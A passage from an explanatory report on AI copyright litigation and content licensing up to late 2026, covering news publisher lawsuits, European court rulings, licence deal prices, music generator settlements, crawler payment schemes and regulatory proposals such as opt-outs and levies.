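These messages are powerful in court because the defendants wrote them, but they are weaker evidence about markets because Turley was giving an opinion. The filings also include Microsoft's finding that click-through rates to the *Times* and the *Daily News* papers were 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine. That gap is about twice the effect of AI Overviews in the randomised experiment, but people may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a search engine. The finding also concerns how Copilot answers questions, not whether training on the articles was lawful.

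OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news plaintiffs asked the court on 4 September 2026 to decide the case without a trial. The dispute covers more than 10.8 million works, according to *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). A ruling would be an important test of market harm because the news publishers have the kind of evidence that the authors suing Meta did not collect.

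On 2 November the *Times*, the *New York Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Orlando Sentinel* sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine. They say Brave copies their articles into an index, sells the text to AI companies and helps readers get round paywalls. In one test by the *Times*, Brave's service for software developers returned 1,291 of an article's 1,295 words. If that is typical, Brave will find it hard to rely on the Google Books ruling, which depended on users seeing only fragments. The newspapers also want the money Brave made by blocking their advertisements and selling its own, a claim that does not depend on copying. Brave had not yet answered in court when the suits became public.

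In early November, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* that Canadian news publishers were suing Anthropic. The owner of *USA Today* had recently sued OpenAI, and the owners of about 400 local titles had sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* had dropped its case against OpenAI in return for a licence.

### England and Germany

European copyright laws list specific exceptions instead of allowing fair use, so judges ask whether copying took place and whether an exception covers it. Authors do not have to prove lost sales first. In November 2025, an English court and a German court ruled differently on whether a trained model contains copies of works.

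Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training happened in Britain. It then argued that the model was an illegal copy brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model did not store any of Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because early versions had produced some images with its watermark. It later got permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

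A week after the English judgment, a court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known songs, and ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple requests. The court held that both the memorised lyrics inside the model and the lyrics shown to users were unauthorised copies. An exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copies made to analyse works, not copies that stay in the model. The judgment was open to appeal.

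The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because a model may contain some works and not others. Llama, for example, had memorised *Harry Potter* but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*. Under the Munich approach, the author of a famous song has a good claim, but an author whose work the model has hardly memorised does not, even if that author has lost more business to AI.

### How much depends on economic evidence

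Proof of harm can change the result of an American case. In April 2026 the Third Circuit found that UpCodes, a searchable library of building codes, was probably making fair use of technical standards that it republished word for word. The standards' publisher had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Ross, which never showed a headnote to its customers, lost in the same court five months later. The cases also differed because the standards UpCodes copied had become part of the law, which the public has a right to read.

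Judges decide which kinds of loss matter before they consider how large the losses are. A perfect study showing that AI novels had halved human authors' sales could have won the case before Chhabria and made no difference before Alsup. A news site may lose as much money when readers get the facts from a chatbot as when they read a pirated article, but only the second loss clearly counts under copyright. No US appeals court has ruled on whether sales lost to AI novels or readers lost to chatbots count in generative AI cases, and a Supreme Court decision on Ross might avoid both questions.

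## Licence deals, crawler fees and government rules, 2023 to 2026

Some AI companies have paid for creative work without waiting for court rulings, partly to avoid lawsuits and partly to get fresh or paywalled material. The Associated Press (AP) licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023. In November 2026, the AP also became the first news publisher Anthropic has paid, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

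### What news publishers have sold

Rob Kelly, who used to run a magazine company's licensing business, keeps a list of AI content deals. The list had 99 deals when he discussed it in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Few publishers disclose their prices, so most of the figures in the table come from press reports.

| Publisher and buyer | Reported payment | Length | Use |
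|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | $250 million in total | five years | training and answers |
| News Corp, Meta | up to $50 million a year | three years | Meta's AI products |
| *New York Times*, Amazon | $20–25 million a year | several years | training and answers |
| People Inc., OpenAI | at least $16 million a year | – | training and answers |
| *Times of India* publisher, OpenAI | about $5 million a year | – | – |
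| Indian Express Group, OpenAI | about $3 million a year | – | – |
| Condé Nast, Meta | undisclosed | several years | – |

The Indian figures come from a trade site that Tobitt cites. The details of the two Meta deals come from *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported the Amazon figure in 2025, and *Adweek* reported the People Inc. figure in 2024. News Corp's $250 million includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, so the cash amount is less.

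Some licences cover training, while others let a chatbot use articles in its answers. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training, but by Kelly's count only 40% to 50% now emphasise it. The court rulings may partly explain the shift, since a company that expects to win on fair use has little reason to pay for training. But chatbots still need new articles to answer questions about events that happen after they are trained. Training also remains part of negotiations. In June 2026 Google was seeking broader permissions from publishers that would let it train on their work, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026).

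Kelly's list also includes a $100 million deal between the *New York Times* and Google. It is doubtful that this counts as an AI licence, because the deal dates from early 2023 and mainly covered showing *Times* articles in Google's existing products.

The OpenAI and Meta deals together bring News Corp at most about $100 million a year, a little over 1% of its revenue. Kelly calls such income "gravy" because the articles already exist and selling them again costs almost nothing. He thinks the OpenAI money could exceed the profit of most of News Corp's individual publications. People Inc.'s AI income is harder to determine. Meta contributed significantly to its "licensing and other" revenue of $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure also includes money from Apple News.

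A licence doesn't seem to protect a publisher's traffic. Brookings reports that publishers with deals initially got many more clicks from AI services than those without. By the end of 2025 this advantage had nearly vanished, and click-through rates from AI services had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level.

In autumn 2026 there were signs that large deals were slowing. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, quotes a consultant who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed, and reports a publishing executive saying that talks had almost stopped. Yet CNN and the British publisher Reach signed with Google shortly before November, the Associated Press deal followed, and news of Condé Nast's agreement with Meta came out on 30 November. Large, well-known publishers can evidently still find buyers, though the pessimism may be more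 accurate for everyone else.

Some deals compensate companies partly by sending them customers. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets users request quotes from businesses such as plumbers. Kelly expects the *Times* to settle its lawsuit on similar terms, with OpenAI helping it sell subscriptions, games and recipes. Such deals suit companies that sell something besides text, but they would do little for a freelance reporter.

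### How much reaches writers

Most journalists have no automatic claim on these payments, but *Le Monde* has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from such deals.

Book contracts are often less clear about who controls AI rights, so publishers may need the author's permission. In November 2024 HarperCollins, which News Corp owns, asked some non-fiction authors to let an AI company train on their older books for three years. The company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, would pay $5,000 a title, split equally between the author and HarperCollins. The Authors Guild welcomed the fact that authors could refuse, but said half was far too much for the publisher.

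The price is higher than the $3,109 per book in Anthropic's settlement, and it covers only three years of use. An author with one eligible book would get about $830 a year, but the offer was limited to selected titles.

### Licensed song generators

Suno and Udio make finished songs from written requests. The three major record companies sued both in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and then Suno the following month. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in September 2026.

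Under Universal's agreement, Udio is to run a subscription service where customers can remix and combine existing recordings. *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal* explains that artists must give permission first and can decide, for instance, whether customers may imitate their voices. They are paid for training and receive further payments, but the amounts are secret. Udio also had to keep users' songs within a "walled garden" during the changeover, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Because these songs could not leave Udio, they could not compete for plays in Spotify's royalty pool.

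Suno replaced all its earlier models on 9 September 2026. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026), the company says it trained the new models from scratch on music from Warner, BMG and Believe, and on data about which of two versions of a song its users preferred. The labels get part of Suno's revenue and decide how to share it with artists. The financial terms and the names of the artists who consented are not public, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026).

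Suno's new models are also relevant to how much harm comes from unlicensed training. Suno says they are better than the old ones. If so, a licensed generator can compete with musicians at least as well as an unlicensed one, and licences will change who gets paid without reducing the competition. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Suno's staff applied what they had learned from running the earlier models. The company has admitted in court that it took training audio for those earlier models from YouTube.

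Session musicians, who play on other people's records, say they have received nothing. The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in June 2026, as Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music* reports. The union's contract with the labels requires further payment when they put a recording to a "new use", and the union argues that training a song generator is one. The labels reply that the clause sets no rate for AI, so the matter should be settled in contract talks, not in court.

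In August the labels asked the judge to dismiss the case, and in September he was considering the request, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If the case goes ahead, the labels may have to reveal which recordings they licensed and on what terms. Universal's agreement with Udio promises payments to artists who opt in, though Houghton's claim that labels keep all the proceeds of these deals may be true for session players.

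Independent musicians have begun to receive offers too. In November 2026 the music generator Sonilo agreed to license music through Symphonic, a distributor. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) says the deal promises to compensate artists for AI training on their music but leaves questions about royalties and consent unanswered.

### Charging for each page or each answer

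A small newspaper has little chance of negotiating with OpenAI directly, so several companies offer to charge AI firms on its behalf. TollBit, whose technology is on more than 7,000 publisher sites, sends bots to a paywall that blocks them unless they pay the site's price. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, introduced a similar system in 2025 and began blocking AI bots on new sites by default. In July 2026 it switched from payment for each page a bot fetches to payment when a page contributes to an answer. Pachal reports that Google and Microsoft are testing similar schemes.

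The switch matters because chatbots fetch many more pages than they use. A study by the marketing company AirOps found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves make it into its final answers. If a bot fetches 1,000 articles at a tenth of a cent each and uses 150, the publishers earn $1 between them. To earn the same from the 150 uses, they need two thirds of a cent for each. Pages that ChatGPT doesn't cite may also shape its answer. Another study cited by Pachal found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on a topic but rarely credits it. Publishers can count bot visits to their own sites, but only the AI company knows what went into an answer.

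Current prices are low. Exa, one of several brokers that crawl the web and sell the text to AI developers, charges $1 for 1,000 full pages. In the earlier example, a site lost 159,600 visits a month, worth about $3,200, to AI Overviews. At Exa's price, the site would have to supply 3.2 million pages a month to make up the loss, even if it received the entire fee. People Inc.'s Jonathan Roberts complains that these brokers take content from the internet for free and sell it.

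None of this works unless a site can keep out bots that don't pay. People Inc. detects tens of thousands of bots every day and blocks all but 38. The *Financial Times* found one trial account trying to open about a million articles in eight hours, from 700,000 internet addresses. A local paper might miss activity like this that a large publisher may notice.

Sites can also state their terms in a file that bots can read. The best-known format, Really Simple Licensing (RSL), appeared in 2025. The file can't stop a bot, but it may have legal force in the EU, where companies can mine works for data unless the owner has reserved that right. For works online, the owner normally has to do so in machine-readable form. In the United States, a company that ignores the file can still argue fair use.

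The organisation behind RSL also negotiates for its members as a group, and in November 2026 it changed its name to the Internet Licensing Collective. Its first customer is Yahoo, which pays a single fee to use members' work in its AI search engine, Scout. The fee depends on revenue, but the collective would not disclose the amount (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Publishers of any size can join. The collective divides the fee according to how Yahoo uses an article and whether it credits the publisher, so an article used to check a fact may earn less than one used in other ways (Deck, 2026, in Nieman Lab's summary of Guaglione's article).

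Collective bargaining could help the owners of interchangeable work, like the two news archives in the Shapley example. But Yahoo is a minor AI company, and the collective has little power over OpenAI or Google unless its members can withhold something those companies need. Promised shares of revenue have also been slow to arrive. As far as Kelly knows, ProRata, a start-up that offers publishers a share of the revenue from AI answers, has not yet paid the publishers that joined.

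### The same gatekeepers

Brookings says publishers in this market face a familiar double bind. Google and Microsoft run AI services that reduce visits to publishers' sites, and they are also building the marketplaces where publishers go to replace the lost income. Brookings adds that the independent intermediaries are mostly start-ups, which a large technology company could buy. Even publishers with direct deals negotiate without knowing how often or for what purpose the buyer uses their work. Local papers, minority-language outlets and individual creators have almost no part in the market.

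This criticism is strongest for Google, because publishers can hardly do without its search engine. It applies less well to the collective or TollBit, which don't run a rival source of news. Brookings receives donations from Google and Microsoft, but its conclusion doesn't favour either company.

Brookings also objects to treating answers and training as separate products. A chatbot can summarise an article only because its model was trained on huge amounts of earlier writing, so a publisher that charges only for the summary is giving away its work for training. That is true, but payments for answers are easier to trace to a particular article than payments for training, and a publisher has to keep reporting to earn them.

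### How the payments compare with AI revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to Fortune. Its four deals in the table come to about $74 million a year.

| | Amount | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four deals with known prices | $74 million a year | 0.15% |
| Mather Economics' estimate for collective licensing | $7.5–17.5 billion a year | 15–35% |
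| The share of music revenue that Spotify pays out | $33 billion a year | about two thirds |

The figure in the first row is too low because it leaves out OpenAI's licences whose prices are secret. But even if those cost ten times as much as the known ones, the total would be 1.6% of revenue. Anthropic's one-off settlement over pirated books is about 20 times the $74 million, so the risk of losing in court has so far brought in far more money than these licences.

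Two thirds is not a reasonable target for AI companies. Spotify's customers pay to hear particular songs, while many of OpenAI's customers want help with a spreadsheet or a computer program. OpenAI also pays for much more computing than a streaming service does.

The middle row takes the range in a November 2026 report by Mather Economics, which sells analytics to publishers, and applies it to OpenAI alone. Mather based the range on a model of how AI systems improve with more training data. That model may help estimate the combined value of all publishers' work, but not what each publisher could charge alone. A payment of 15% is therefore unlikely unless publishers bargain together or governments require it.

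### Britain's opt-out from AI search

To strengthen publishers' bargaining position, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google on 3 June 2026 to let them keep their pages out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without leaving ordinary search. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) also covers training and Google's AI products outside search. Publishers can choose page by page, and Google may not lower the ranking of those that opt out. Google must also credit its sources clearly and tell publishers how users engage with their work in AI features, which should help them negotiate with better information.

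Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to comply fully. It has already introduced some of the controls, and many UK publishers have used them, according to MediaCat's *Study*. Google says it will test the controls in Britain before offering them worldwide.

Some publishers asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because they might feel obliged to appear in one but not the other. The CMA saw no convincing case for finer controls at this stage. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the Movement for an Open Web, objects that the rules give publishers no way to get paid.

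The opt-out removes Google's strongest threat, but it mainly helps publishers with exclusive material to bargain, because Google can still answer from another site's report of the same facts. The CMA seems to recognise that the opt-out may not be enough, as it has said it may propose further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value".

### The European inquiry

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google was abusing its dominance by using publishers' work in AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. In summer 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, suggests that the replies may determine whether the Commission considers the opt-out enough.

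French publishers want money as well as control. Google launched its AI search features in France on 22 July, and by mid-August a press association had asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October, five publishers' groups gave the Commission evidence from the French launch. The Commission's inquiry was still open then and could end in a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A fine would go to public budgets, so publishers would gain only if the Commission also changed Google's terms.

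### Compulsory licences and levies

Under a compulsory licence, AI companies could use any work they had obtained lawfully, and would pay a rate set by a regulator. Peukert recommends this in a study for the European Parliament, arguing that voluntary deals produce patchy, biased training data because companies buy from only a few large owners. A regulator could also weigh what creators need to keep working against the cost to AI developers and their users. Small publishers would be paid without having to negotiate.

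The main objection is that creators would lose the right to refuse. Many illustrators don't want to train a competitor at any price, and almost everyone Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to ask first. A House of Lords committee sided with them and recommended that the British government rule out any copyright exception for training and concentrate on licensing, transparency and enforcement. Brookings proposes a compromise in which the licence covers everyone by default but publishers can withdraw and make their own deals. The most valuable publishers would probably withdraw, which would leave the common licence with less to offer.

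A regulator would also have to choose a rate with very little evidence. The few known prices come from a market where nobody is sure whether the law requires payment. If the rate is too low, compulsory licensing would make the present losses permanent. If it is too high, it would favour the largest AI companies, which can best afford to pay.

A levy would avoid some of these problems, because a government could tax AI revenue and spend the money on new work without deciding what any novel or article contributed to a model. A 1% levy on OpenAI's revenue would raise $500 million a year, nearly seven times its known licence payments. Divided equally among TollBit's 7,000 sites, that would be about $71,000 each, perhaps enough for one reporter. But authors, musicians and illustrators would have an equally good claim, and somebody would have to choose among them. AI companies would object that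 those with licences were paying twice. A government could let them deduct what they already pay, as Australia does with its levy on platforms.

In December 2025 a committee set up by the Indian government proposed a compulsory licence for training, with royalties based on AI companies' revenue and no right for creators to opt out. The European Parliament study and the Lords report are only recommendations. As of December 2026, none of the EU, Britain and the United States had a compulsory licence or levy for AI training in force.
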